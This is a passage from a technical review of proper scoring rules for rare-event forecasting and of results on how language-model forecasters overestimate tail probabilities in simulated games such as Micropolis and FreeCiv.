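| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five trained models had better Brier scores than the original. For comparison, a base-rate forecaster would have scored 0.204. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original model, and their calibration curves generally lay closer to the diagonal. Calibration varied more than the Brier score. The models trained on the log score and Beta(2,8) had the lowest calibration errors, while Beta(8,8) brought little improvement, perhaps because it does little to reward accuracy at low probabilities.

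Turtel and colleagues then used a statistical model to divide each improvement in the Brier score into parts due to changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is variation in the forecasts that tracks what happens, and noise is variation that does not. The numbers below are percentages of the original model's estimated Brier score, and positive numbers are improvements.

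| Score used in training | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | 2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 6.6 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 3.7 | 3.7 | −1.6 |

Training on the log score led to almost the same total improvement as training on the Brier score, but it removed more noise and added less information. Turtel and colleagues suggest that extra information is especially useful for deciding which cases to look at first, and that low noise is especially useful when acting on a single forecast. Noise matters less if one can average several forecasts.

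Each row comes from a single training run, so chance could explain some of the differences. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the training three times for the log and Brier scores, the small advantages of Brier training disappeared. Its average Brier score was 0.166, compared with 0.165 for log training, and both had an AUROC of 0.740. But log training still gave better calibration (an ECE of 0.043 against 0.066), and the difference between information and noise remained. The models also used unequal amounts of computing power, since the one trained with Beta(8,8) wrote about seven times as many tokens as the one trained with the spherical score.

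The experiment provides little evidence about rare events. The events happened in 28.5% of the test questions, and Turtel and colleagues did not report results for improbable events separately. They also raised every probability below 0.1% to 0.1%. Beta(2,8) is also poorly suited to very low thresholds, even though it emphasises fairly low ones. Its weight falls to zero as the threshold approaches zero, and only 0.3% of its weight is on thresholds below 1%, compared with 1% for the Brier score. A Beta weighting can emphasise the lowest thresholds only if α is 1 or less.

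### Zero forecasts, few events and wrong answers

The most common objection to the log score is that it gives an infinite penalty when an event forecast at 0% happens. Jewson considers this appropriate, since nobody can be completely certain. Machete's *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2012) adds that Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for estimating probabilities, never gives a possible outcome a probability of zero.

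In practice, evaluators usually set a floor on forecast probabilities, as Turtel and colleagues did. With a floor of 0.1%, the worst possible log score is about 6.9 nats, and the score can no longer distinguish a chance of one in 1,000 from one in a million. This has little effect on the average score. If an event's true probability is 0.01%, raising a correct forecast to 0.1% adds only about 0.001 excess bits. But the floor must be well below the lowest probability at which anyone would act, or the score won't reflect differences that matter to those people.

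A different score does not provide more evidence, either. Serafini and colleagues considered 10,000 places where an earthquake might occur. One forecaster gave each place a probability of 0.1%, and another gave a third of that. The researchers calculated a confidence interval for the difference in scores and chose a winner only if the interval excluded zero. With both the Brier score and the log score, the higher forecast won if there were more than 12 earthquakes, and the lower one won if there were fewer than two. If the higher forecast is correct, the expected number of earthquakes is ten and the chance of more than 12 is only about 21%, so most of the time even 10,000 forecasts would not be enough to show that it was better.

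Wrongly recorded outcomes cause further trouble. Paleka and colleagues note that the prediction market Polymarket has resolved some questions incorrectly, and that an automated method based on web search got 1% to 5% of its resolutions wrong. In an appendix, they consider questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, where a fraction η of outcomes are recorded the wrong way round. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities has an expected log score of 1/2 + η. Someone who moves every forecast below t up to t, and every forecast above 1 − t down to 1 − t, can do better. The best value is:

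t = 2η/(1 + 2η)

If 2% of outcomes are wrong, t is 3.8%, so the forecaster would do best by never going below 3.8% or above 96.2%. The gain is small in this example, 0.0008 on a score of 0.52, because few questions have extreme probabilities.

The effect is much larger on a set of rare events. Suppose every event has a true probability of 0.1% and 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. About 2.1% of questions will then have a recorded event, and 95% of those events will be mistakes. A forecaster who correctly says 0.1% gets an expected log score of 0.146, while one who says 2.1% gets 0.102. The correct forecaster's score is therefore 43% worse under the log score, but only 2% worse under the Brier score. The log score penalises the correct forecaster more because it gives so much weight to low thresholds.

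But rarity makes the problem easier to correct. Among 1,000 such questions, only about 21 would have a recorded event, so evaluators could check each of those by hand. This would remove nearly all the harmful errors, because very few real events would be recorded as non-events.

### Who decides the threshold

A deeper objection is that choosing a threshold requires a value judgment. Misses and false alarms harm different people, who may disagree about how to weigh those harms. Machete accepts that choosing a score means deciding which errors one prefers. Suppose an event has a true probability of 5%, and two forecasters say 2% and 8%. Their expected Brier scores are the same. Under the log score, the 8% forecast does better: its expected penalty is 0.010 bits higher than that of forecasting the true probability, compared with 0.023 bits for the 2% forecast. Under the spherical score, the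 2% forecast does slightly better. Machete recommends the log score for droughts in the United Kingdom, where underestimating the risk could lead to water shortages. He recommends the spherical score for extreme inflation, where exaggerating the risk could cause panic buying.

Supporters of tailored scores reply that using the Brier score doesn't avoid this choice, because weighting all thresholds equally is also a value judgment, and one that evaluators rarely defend. Half of the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which make sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. Few people would take that view of an accident that could kill someone.

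Evaluators can also postpone the choice by reporting the average loss at every threshold. Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend plotting it as a Murphy curve, scaled so that the area under the curve equals the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve lies below another's at every threshold, that forecaster is better under every proper score, and nobody needs to agree on how to weigh the different errors. For example, among the solar-flare forecasters mentioned earlier, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration had a lower average loss than the Korean Space Weather Agency at every threshold.

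If the curves cross, the better forecaster depends on the threshold, and someone has to decide which thresholds matter. For rare, high-stakes events, the crossing may be hard to see, because thresholds below 1% take up a hundredth of the width of a plot with a linear scale. A logarithmic scale would show them clearly.

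## Can rare questions be scored on their own?

Critics of overall scores disagree about what should replace them, but they all want evaluators to examine rare questions separately. Whether this is fair depends on how evaluators select the questions. They can select them by outcome, forecast, topic or, in a simulation, true probability. Selection is fair if it uses only information the forecaster had at the time of the forecast. Otherwise, even an ideal forecaster can look bad.

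### Selecting by outcome

After a disaster, people ask who predicted it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) points out that if evaluators look only at catastrophes that happened, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a good strategy. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, the press attributed superior foresight to economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

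Suppose there are 1,000 questions, each about whether a different system will have a serious accident. The risk is 10% for 100 of the systems and 1% for the other 900. Nineteen accidents happen, ten in the first group and nine in the second. An expert knows each system's risk and forecasts it, while an alarmist forecasts 90% every time. The table gives their Brier scores.

| | All 1,000 questions | Only the 19 accidents |
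|---|---|---|
| Expert (10% or 1%) | 0.018 | 0.891 |
| Base-rate forecaster (1.9%) | 0.019 | 0.962 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.795 | 0.010 |

The alarmist looks almost perfect if the evaluator scores only the accidents, because this leaves out the 981 false alarms. Reporting a hit rate without the false-alarm rate has the same fault, since someone who always warns gets a perfect hit rate.

Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. One forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" added a large constant to it. Across all outcomes, the first forecaster had a log score of 1.22 and the extremist 5.90, where lower is better. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist scored better, with 1.88 against 2.30. This reversal happens only when outcomes are hard to predict, because if the predictable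 part is large enough, the better forecaster also scores better on the extreme cases.

Scoring only rare outcomes can also reverse the ranking of real forecasts. Lerch and colleagues compared statistical models of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. For forecasts one quarter ahead, a model with changing parameters had a better log score than a simpler one (0.83 against 1.04, where lower is better). When they scored only the weakest tenth or so of quarters, the simpler model seemed better (1.63 against 2.02). When they scored only quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter.

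Giving disasters extra weight, instead of discarding everything else, causes a milder form of the problem. Suppose an evaluator multiplies the score by w whenever the event happens. A forecaster who believes the event has probability p then gets the best expected score by reporting:

best report = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

If an event's probability p is 1% and the score is weighted w = 99 times as heavily when the event happens, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 50%. The score is therefore improper, even though a miss may be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The beta family avoids this because its weights apply to decision thresholds, which do not depend on the outcome.

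### Weighted proper scores

Statisticians have developed scores that emphasise extreme outcomes and remain proper. They are meant for forecasts of a quantity, such as the height of a flood, where the forecaster spreads probability over all possible values. Suppose only floods above five metres matter. The censored likelihood score, which Diks and colleagues proposed in 2011, is then:

- flood above five metres: −ln(probability density given to the observed height)
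- any other outcome: −ln(1 − probability given to a flood above five metres)

The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster spreads probability below five metres, but it always depends on the total probability given to a large flood. When no large flood comes, someone who gave it 90% loses 2.3, while someone who gave it 2% loses 0.02. When Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulation, with the top 5% of outcomes as the region of interest, the well-informed forecaster scored 0.164 and the extremist 2.205.

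Another method, the threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score, turns the forecast into a series of yes-or-no questions about whether the flood will exceed each possible height. It then adds up the Brier scores for these questions, giving more weight to the heights that matter most.

Some weighted scores are proper but unsuitable for rare events. The conditional likelihood score counts only large floods, and depends only on how the forecaster divided probability among heights above five metres. A forecaster who gives large floods a 2% chance gets the same score as one who gives them 90%, if both divide that probability among the heights in the same proportions. Allen (2023), in *Weighted scoringRules*, notes that such a score is undefined if the forecaster gave large floods zero probability, and advises against using it for rare events unless every outcome gets some weight. Holzmann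 and Klar (2017), in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, show that evaluators can fix the score by adding any strictly proper score for the total probability of a large flood. Adding the log score gives the censored likelihood score.

These methods do little for yes-or-no questions. When the question is only whether an accident happens, there is no magnitude to measure, so the censored likelihood score becomes the ordinary log score.

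Even for forecasts of quantities, weighting may not help identify the better forecaster. In most of their simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores identified the better forecaster no more often than unweighted ones. If a sample contains no extreme outcomes, a weighted score ranks highest whoever gave them the lowest probability. In one test with 100 outcomes, as the threshold rose, two of the weighted scores more and more often ranked the forecast that underestimated extremes higher.

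Holzmann and Klar reply that this test could not have shown the benefit of weighting. The competing forecasts were equally good outside the extreme region, so ignoring their performance there gained nothing. Weighting is useful when a forecast is good on extremes but poor elsewhere, since an unweighted score penalises it for errors the user does not care about.

### Selecting by forecast

Selecting questions by forecast is sound because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. An evaluator can collect all forecasts below 5% and compare their average with the share of those events that happened.

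Scoring only the forecasts below a threshold, such as 5%, works for checking calibration but not for ranking forecasters. A forecaster could keep any question that seemed difficult out of the score by forecasting 6%. Two forecasters would also be scored on different questions, depending on where each gave low forecasts. To compare them fairly, an evaluator could select questions using someone else's forecast, such as a market price recorded in advance.

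A model can also give rare events forecasts that are too high. If it gives 20% to events with a true chance of 1%, those events make the observed frequency among its 20% forecasts too low. Evaluators who check only forecasts below 5% would miss this error.

### Selecting by topic

Forecasters know what a question is about, so we can fairly expect them to be calibrated on safety questions as well as on the whole set. Checking each topic separately also prevents errors on different topics from cancelling out. But evaluators have to choose the topics before they see the outcomes.

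*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the reason with two cities. A forecaster predicts an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days in city A and 20% on each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, as forecast. The mayor of A complains that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about her city's sunny days than about B's, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so she can't reasonably expect accurate forecasts for those days alone.

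Hébert-Johnson and colleagues call a forecaster multicalibrated if it is calibrated on every group in a given list. For every group S on the list and every forecast value v, with a small tolerance α, this means:

|v − average true probability among members of S with forecast v| ≤ α

The groups can overlap, as accidents at chemical plants and accidents in winter do. They need to be identifiable from the data the forecaster had.

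With a detailed list, multicalibration also requires some discrimination. The safety team in the earlier example reports a 2% risk for all 100 of its company's systems, although it knows that ten of them have a 20% risk. If those ten share an old type of valve, and the list includes systems with that valve, the forecasts fail because the group's forecast is 2% and its actual rate is 20%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues had a similar case in mind, in which a lender gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a loan. This may be right on average, but it is unfair to the members who could repay.

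Any existing forecaster can provably be made multicalibrated, meaning calibrated within each group on a chosen list, without increasing its mean squared distance from the true probabilities. However, each group must make up a large enough share of the population. Calibration on every possible group would require perfect forecasts, which nobody can learn from a limited sample.

Multicalibrated forecasts can also take far more data to produce than forecasts that are only calibrated overall. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), an overall calibration error of ε requires about 1/ε² past cases, because a forecaster can estimate the base rate and give it as every forecast. Multicalibration requires about 1/ε³ if the list of groups grows as ε shrinks. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, an error of 0.01 would then require a million cases instead of 10,000. If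 the list is fixed, multicalibration also requires about 1/ε², but the constant may be large because ten overlapping groups can divide the cases into as many as 1,024 combinations.

That paper's error measure is poorly suited to rare topics because it weights each group's error by the group's share of all cases, as ECE does with bins. An evaluator concerned about safety should report the unweighted gap for the safety questions.

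Searching for bad topics after the outcomes are known is another form of selecting by outcome. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 2% to every question in 50 topics of 100 independent questions each. There is a 54% chance that at least one topic will have six or more events, though only two are expected in each. An evaluator who finds such a topic has to test the forecaster on new questions from it before concluding that the forecasts there are wrong.

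### Selecting by true probability

In a simulation, evaluators can choose questions by the true probability of each event. Lee and colleagues define their tail questions this way to avoid the forecaster's dilemma, since the selection does not depend on whether the event happens in any particular run. But this selection uses information that the forecasters don't have. The true probability depends on the complete state of the simulated world, while forecasters see only a written report about it, so questions that look the same to them can have very different probabilities.

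Suppose 100 questions look alike, but 90 have a true probability of 1% and ten have 50%. The expected number of events is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9, so a single forecast for all 100 questions is calibrated only if it is 5.9%. An evaluator who selects the 90 tail questions will find that this forecast is almost six times their true probability. The table compares the 5.9% forecast with a 1% forecast by excess log score, in bits.

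| Forecast for every question | 90 questions at 1% | Ten questions at 50% | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9% | 0.047 | 1.085 | 0.151 |
| 1% | 0 | 2.329 | 0.233 |

The 1% forecast is perfect on the tail questions, but it is the worse forecast overall and badly miscalibrated, because 5.9% of the events happen. Selecting the tail set this way therefore favours forecasters whose probabilities are too low on every question.

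Lee and colleagues discuss the same effect for questions in the middle of the range. In their example, the report contains no useful information, and the evaluator selects worlds so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who knows the average probability m in all worlds, before selection, would sensibly forecast m every time. The expected excess Brier score is then:

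1/12 + (m − 1/2)²

If m is 20%, this is 0.173, compared with 0.083 for someone who always says 50%. Lee and colleagues note that selecting on information given to the forecaster, such as the question type, would not have this effect.

Their data show that this overestimate can be large. For questions about FreeCiv, a strategy game, they built a base-rate forecaster that uses the average probability of similar questions in other games. Its forecasts averaged 17% on tail questions whose true probability averaged only 2%. A language model that overestimates the probabilities of the same questions is not necessarily badly calibrated, so evaluators need to compare its overestimate with the base-rate forecaster's.

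Selecting by forecast is also no longer sound if the evaluator has already selected by true probability. In a set of FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, the language models' forecasts below 10% averaged 4.9%, while the true probabilities for those questions averaged 43.6%. Part of this gap exists because the set excludes questions with true probabilities below 5%, on which very low forecasts would have been right.

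### How many questions are enough

Even a soundly selected set of questions may contain too few events to support any conclusion. If an event has probability p on each of n independent questions, the chance that it never happens is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no accidents happen among 100 systems, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is therefore about 3%.

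Medical researchers call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use it to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in trials. The rule also applies to subgroups. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 people has the side effect, the limit is 0.1%, but for the 300 participants over 75 it is 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, and for how long. An evaluator who reports that a model made no dangerous errors should answer the same questions.

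The rule also limits what simulations can show. In the city-building game, 826 of the 3,000 questions were about events that happened in none of the 1,000 runs. Lee and colleagues point out that this puts an upper bound of 0.3% on each event's probability but doesn't show that the probability is zero.

If events do happen, the precision of the observed rate depends mainly on how many there are. With 1,000 independent questions at a true probability of 1%, the expected number of events is ten, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. Chance alone moves the observed rate between about 0.4% and 1.6% in 95% of samples. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value would take about 9,500 questions.

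Suppose a forecaster says 1% every time but the true rate is 2%. An evaluator needs nearly 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the error at the usual 5% significance level. If the forecast is 0.1% and the true rate is 0.2%, the evaluator needs nearly 10,000.

These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which they often are not. One financial crisis could decide dozens of questions about bank failures. If 1,000 questions came in 100 clusters of ten, and every question in a cluster had the same answer, they would provide no more information than 100 independent questions. At a true rate of 1%, the observed rate could then easily be anywhere from 0% to 3%. Lee and colleagues allow for such dependence in some of their margins of error by resampling each city's questions as a group instead of individually.

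### Bias in small samples

Chance also distorts the terms of Murphy's decomposition. Even if a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the observed frequency in a bin will differ somewhat from the forecast. The reliability term squares these differences, so they don't cancel out. Each bin with a true event rate r adds r(1 − r)/N to the expected reliability term, where N is the total number of questions. More bins therefore make a calibrated forecaster look worse. They can also make a forecaster with no discrimination look better, because random differences between the bins' observed frequencies count as resolution.

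Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard calculation overestimates the reliability term and underestimates the uncertainty term, while its estimate of resolution can err either way. They prove that no decomposition can be free of bias, but propose one with smaller biases. In the notation used earlier, where bin k has nₖ forecasts and an observed frequency fₖ, and b is the base rate, the correction starts from the estimated noise within bins:

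C = Σ (nₖ/N) × fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

The sum leaves out bins with only one forecast, which provide no way to estimate the noise. The corrected terms are:

- reliability − C
- resolution − C + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)
- uncertainty + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The additions and subtractions cancel, so the Brier score does not change.

Suppose 100 systems each have a 2% risk of an accident, and a forecaster divides them into ten groups of ten with forecasts that differ only negligibly from 2%. The forecaster has no discrimination. Two accidents happen, in different groups, so the observed frequency is 10% in two groups and 0% in the other eight. The noise estimate C is 2 × 0.1 × 0.09/9 = 0.0020.

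| | Standard | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0016 | −0.0004 |
| Resolution | 0.0016 | −0.0002 |
| Uncertainty | 0.0196 | 0.0198 |
| Brier score | 0.0196 | 0.0196 |

The standard calculation gives the forecaster a resolution equal to 8% of the uncertainty term, all of it due to chance. The corrected value is slightly below zero. True resolution cannot be negative, but an estimate of it can be, because the estimate errs in both directions. If both accidents had happened in the same group, which had a one in 11 chance, the corrected resolution would have been 0.0020. The corrected resolution averages exactly zero, the true value, over all the ways two accidents could fall among the groups.

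*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) tested the correction on simulated sets of 250 forecasts with a true resolution of 0.0292. Over 100 sets, the standard method overestimated resolution by 0.0032 on average, while the corrected method underestimated it by 0.0003. The corrected estimates varied slightly more from set to set. The correction removes most of the average error, but it cannot make a single small set informative.

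A related correction applies when evaluators estimate how often a model answers a question correctly by sampling k answers and taking the share that are right, s. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts s(1 − s)/(k − 1) from the Brier score to remove the effect of noise in that estimate. With nine correct answers out of ten, the correction is 0.01. It is the same for every method of estimating confidence, so it doesn't change which method scores best. Ferro and Fricker's correction depends on how each forecaster's forecasts fall into bins, so it can change which forecaster seems better calibrated.

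### Substitutes for missing outcomes

Since no correction can supply events that did not happen, evaluators may have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as in simulated worlds. Simulations can quickly provide thousands of rare events, with true probabilities known to within sampling error. Using them as evidence assumes that forecasters make the same kinds of errors in the simulation as in reality. A model may also already know the rules of a published game, or fail because the report it is given omits something important.

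Lee and colleagues found that language models forecasting quantities in the game FreeCiv set the upper end of their ranges too low. Outcomes should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but in forecasts made 150 turns ahead, 56% did. The same error appeared with real data on American measles seasons between 1928 and 1962, where 82% of outcomes exceeded the 75th percentile in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead. This is some evidence that errors in simulations carry over to the real world, although it concerns quantities and not rare yes-or-no events. Whether training a model to forecast better in simulations would also improve its real-world forecasts is untested.

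Evaluators can also score forecasts of precursor events, such as near misses, which happen more often than accidents. Suppose 10% of systems have a near miss each year and one near miss in 100 leads to an accident, for an accident rate of 0.1%. Among 1,000 independent systems, an evaluator would expect about 100 near misses but only one accident, with a 37% chance of seeing none, so near misses allow a much more precise test. But to draw conclusions about accidents, the evaluator has to assume that the share of near misses that lead to accidents is known and roughly the same for every system. If the share is actually one in 30, the true accident rate will be more than three times the estimate, however many near misses there are. Near misses also provide no information about accidents that happen without warning.

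Evaluators can also pool similar questions, on the assumption that their true probabilities are close. Lee and colleagues tested several ways of doing this when building base rates for FreeCiv. Matching questions by wording and time horizon gave an average loss of 0.268 bits on tail questions. Ignoring details of the wording, so that completing "at least one wonder" and completing at least three counted as the same kind of question, raised the loss to 0.475 bits. Using a single rate for the whole game raised it to 0.816 bits.

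But closer matching leaves fewer questions in each pool. The best of these base rates typically drew on 28 similar questions, which was enough because Lee and colleagues had run each game 1,000 times. A real question has only one outcome, and 28 similar questions with no events would give an upper bound of about 10% on the event rate.

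## How language-model forecasters do on rare events

On general question sets, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, lists several systems whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines several models, whereas the models in the Polymarket study described earlier saw only the question. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was 14% to 16%.

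ForecastBench generates some questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics and takes others from prediction markets and forecasting sites. AI systems matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. In July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions too.

The comparison is indirect, however, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024 and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from those. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that databases can answer some of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. It also suspects that some systems mostly copy market prices, since GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

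*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters competed against a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

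All these results are averages over mixed questions, so they say little about rare events. Simulated worlds provide better evidence on those.

### Rare events in a simulated city

Lee and colleagues tested 24 language models in Micropolis, an open-source version of the 1989 game SimCity. They ran 15 of the game's cities without a player and paused each one after 20 and 30 game years, which gave 30 starting points. From each, they ran the city forward 1,000 times to find the true probability of each event.

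For each starting point, the models read a report on the city's current state, the history of six measures such as population, and the disasters so far. They then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four periods, from three to ten game years ahead. Disasters are a good test of rare-event forecasting because some strike at a fixed rate, while others become more likely as the city changes or can happen only after some quantity passes a limit, so a good forecaster has to work out which cities are at risk.

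Of the 3,000 questions, 940 were tail questions. Another 983 were mid-range questions, with true probabilities between 5% and 95%.

The models did fairly well on the mid-range questions. All but one beat always forecasting 50%, and 17 beat a base-rate forecast, which was the average probability for the same question in other cities. The models' ranking depended largely on discrimination, meaning how closely their forecasts rose and fell with the true probabilities.

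On the tail questions, every model's forecasts were too high on average. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. No model beat a forecaster who always says 5%, although 16 beat the base-rate forecaster. For a single event with a 1.5% chance, the table shows the excess Brier score and excess bits that errors of this size produce, meaning the loss beyond that of a perfect forecast.

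| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Excess bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 18% | 0.027 | 0.21 |
| 30% | 0.081 | 0.42 |

A model whose forecasts average 5% can score worse than a constant forecast of 5%. Suppose a set of events all have a true probability of 1.5%, and the model gives 1% to half of them and 9% to the other half. Its average loss is 0.038 bits, compared with 0.025 for the constant forecast. Varying the forecasts improves the score only if they follow the variation in true probabilities.

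More capable models overestimated less. Lee and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The rank correlation between a model's index score and its average tail forecast was −0.68, where −1 would mean that the average forecast fell with every step up in capability. The strongest models tested were Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer versions have since come out, and they should overestimate less if the trend holds.

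### Rare events in a strategy game

Lee and colleagues repeated the test in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations explore, trade and fight. They played eight games to turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times to turn 210. The questions included whether one civilization would capture a city from another or split in a civil war.

| | City simulator | Strategy game |
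|---|---|---|
| Tail questions | 940 | 300 |
| Average true probability | 1.5% | 2% |
| Range of models' average forecasts | 5% to 30% | 13% to 34% |
| Models that beat a constant 5% | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Models that beat the base-rate forecaster | 16 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Rank correlation between capability and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.34 |

The nine models that beat the base-rate forecaster in the strategy game gave the lowest forecasts on all kinds of questions. This helped them on tail questions but hurt them on mid-range ones, where every model's forecasts were too low on average. Models ranked almost the same by their average tail forecast as by their average mid-range forecast, with a correlation of 0.94. A good tail score in this game may therefore reflect a general tendency to give low forecasts rather than an ability to identify which events are rare.

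The models' discrimination was also weak. On the mid-range questions, no model's forecasts correlated above 0.27 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for the base-rate forecaster. No model beat the base-rate forecaster on these questions, or even a constant forecast of 50%.

At least a tenth of the strategy game's tail questions had a true probability of 0.1% or less. Someone who prepares for any event with at least a 1% chance should ignore those and prepare for the ones at 4%. If a model gives all of them 13% or more, that person will prepare for every one, which is safe but may be too expensive to sustain.

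### How much of the overestimate comes from selection

Part of the overestimate comes from selecting questions by their true probability, which, as explained earlier, makes even sensible forecasts look too high.

The figures for the city simulator show how large this effect could be. Besides the tail and mid-range questions, the set contained 826 questions about events that did not happen in any run and 251 about events with a probability of at least 95%. The mid-range events had an average probability of 28%, and the base rate across all 3,000 questions was about 18%. A forecaster who gave this base rate for every question would be perfectly calibrated on the whole set but would overestimate the average probability of the tail events twelvefold.

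Models that averaged 5% to 10% on the tail questions therefore correctly gave these events much lower probabilities than the rest. They may have been as well calibrated as their limited information allowed. An average of 30% is harder to justify, since forecasting the base rate for every question would have been more accurate.

For the same reason, the models' failure to beat a constant 5% forecast is weak evidence against them. That forecast is the upper limit of the tail range, which the models did not know. It cannot lose more than 0.074 bits on a tail question, whereas the models lost 0.33 bits on average in the strategy game.

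The base-rate forecaster is a fairer reference because selection affects it too. Its average forecast on tail questions in the strategy game was 17%, so most of the models' range of 13% to 34% lies above it. Eight of the 24 models failed to beat it in the city simulator, and 15 failed in the strategy game. Something other than selection must explain these failures, although the base-rate forecaster did have an advantage, because it had data on how often similar events happened in thousands of other runs.

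Selection therefore seems able to explain the best models' overestimates, but not the weakest models'. A cleaner test would take all 3,000 questions, including those about events that never happened, group them by forecast, and compare each group's average forecast with its average true probability. The replays make this possible without waiting for any outcomes.

The models also lacked information about the inner state of each simulation. To test how much this mattered, Lee and colleagues used a third simulator, Starsim, which models an epidemic among 5,000 people. The models read the disease's parameters and the number of infections so far, then forecast how many more people would catch it. Only seven of the 24 models forecast better than a standard set of epidemic equations given only the same report. Better forecasts were therefore possible from that information, at least on this simpler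 problem of predicting a quantity.

Other features of the test may have made the models look worse than they are. Lee and colleagues set each model's reasoning to the lowest level available and asked up to 50 questions at once. In a small check with seven models and 200 mid-range questions from the strategy game, more reasoning improved five of the models, but all seven still scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%. In the city prompt, the researchers also told the models that they would receive a Brier score, but scored tail questions with the log score, in bits. Under the Brier score, no forecast between 0% and 5% can lose more than 0.0025 on a tail question, so a model optimizing for that score gains little by distinguishing 0.1% from 4%. Nobody has tested whether naming the log score in the prompt would change the forecasts.

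### Reacting to new information

Someone watching for a rare disaster also needs to know how much a warning sign should change its probability. In the strategy game, Lee and colleagues asked models for a forecast, revealed one true fact about turns 61 to 90, and asked again. A typical fact was that a civilization had lost three cities.

When a new fact was linked to a change of more than five percentage points in the event's true probability, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them by the wrong amount, so on average the second forecasts were no more accurate than the first. None of the models beat a base-rate forecaster that ignored the new fact.

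Lee and colleagues combined each model's scores in these simulations and compared the resulting ranking with two rankings based on real questions. The rank correlation was 0.90 with the Metaculus leaderboard but only 0.37 with ForecastBench. The agreement with Metaculus suggests that the simulations measure something relevant to real forecasting. But all 24 models overestimated the probabilities of rare events, so even a model that ranks high on Metaculus can get these probabilities wrong.

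### Growth that can suddenly stop

More capable models gave better forecasts of rare events in those simulations, but Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had earlier found an exception in *Is Capability a Liability?*. They studied quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as the number of cases in an epidemic. For each quantity, a model gave five percentiles. The 90th percentile, for example, is the value that the outcome has a 10% chance of exceeding, according to the model.

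Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. They used an earlier version of the strategy-game benchmark with 28 models. For the shortest forecasts, more capable models had better scores, with a rank correlation of 0.67. For the longest, the correlation was −0.42, so more capable models tended to do worse, though the margin of error was wide (−0.72 to −0.02).

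Under the Brier score, however, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions about the same games (correlation 0.45). To check whether the type of question explained the difference, Merrill and colleagues took the percentile forecasts for four quantities that often fell and calculated from them the probability that each would end up above its median outcome. For these forecasts, the correlation with capability was 0.50 under the Brier score and −0.51 under the CRPS.

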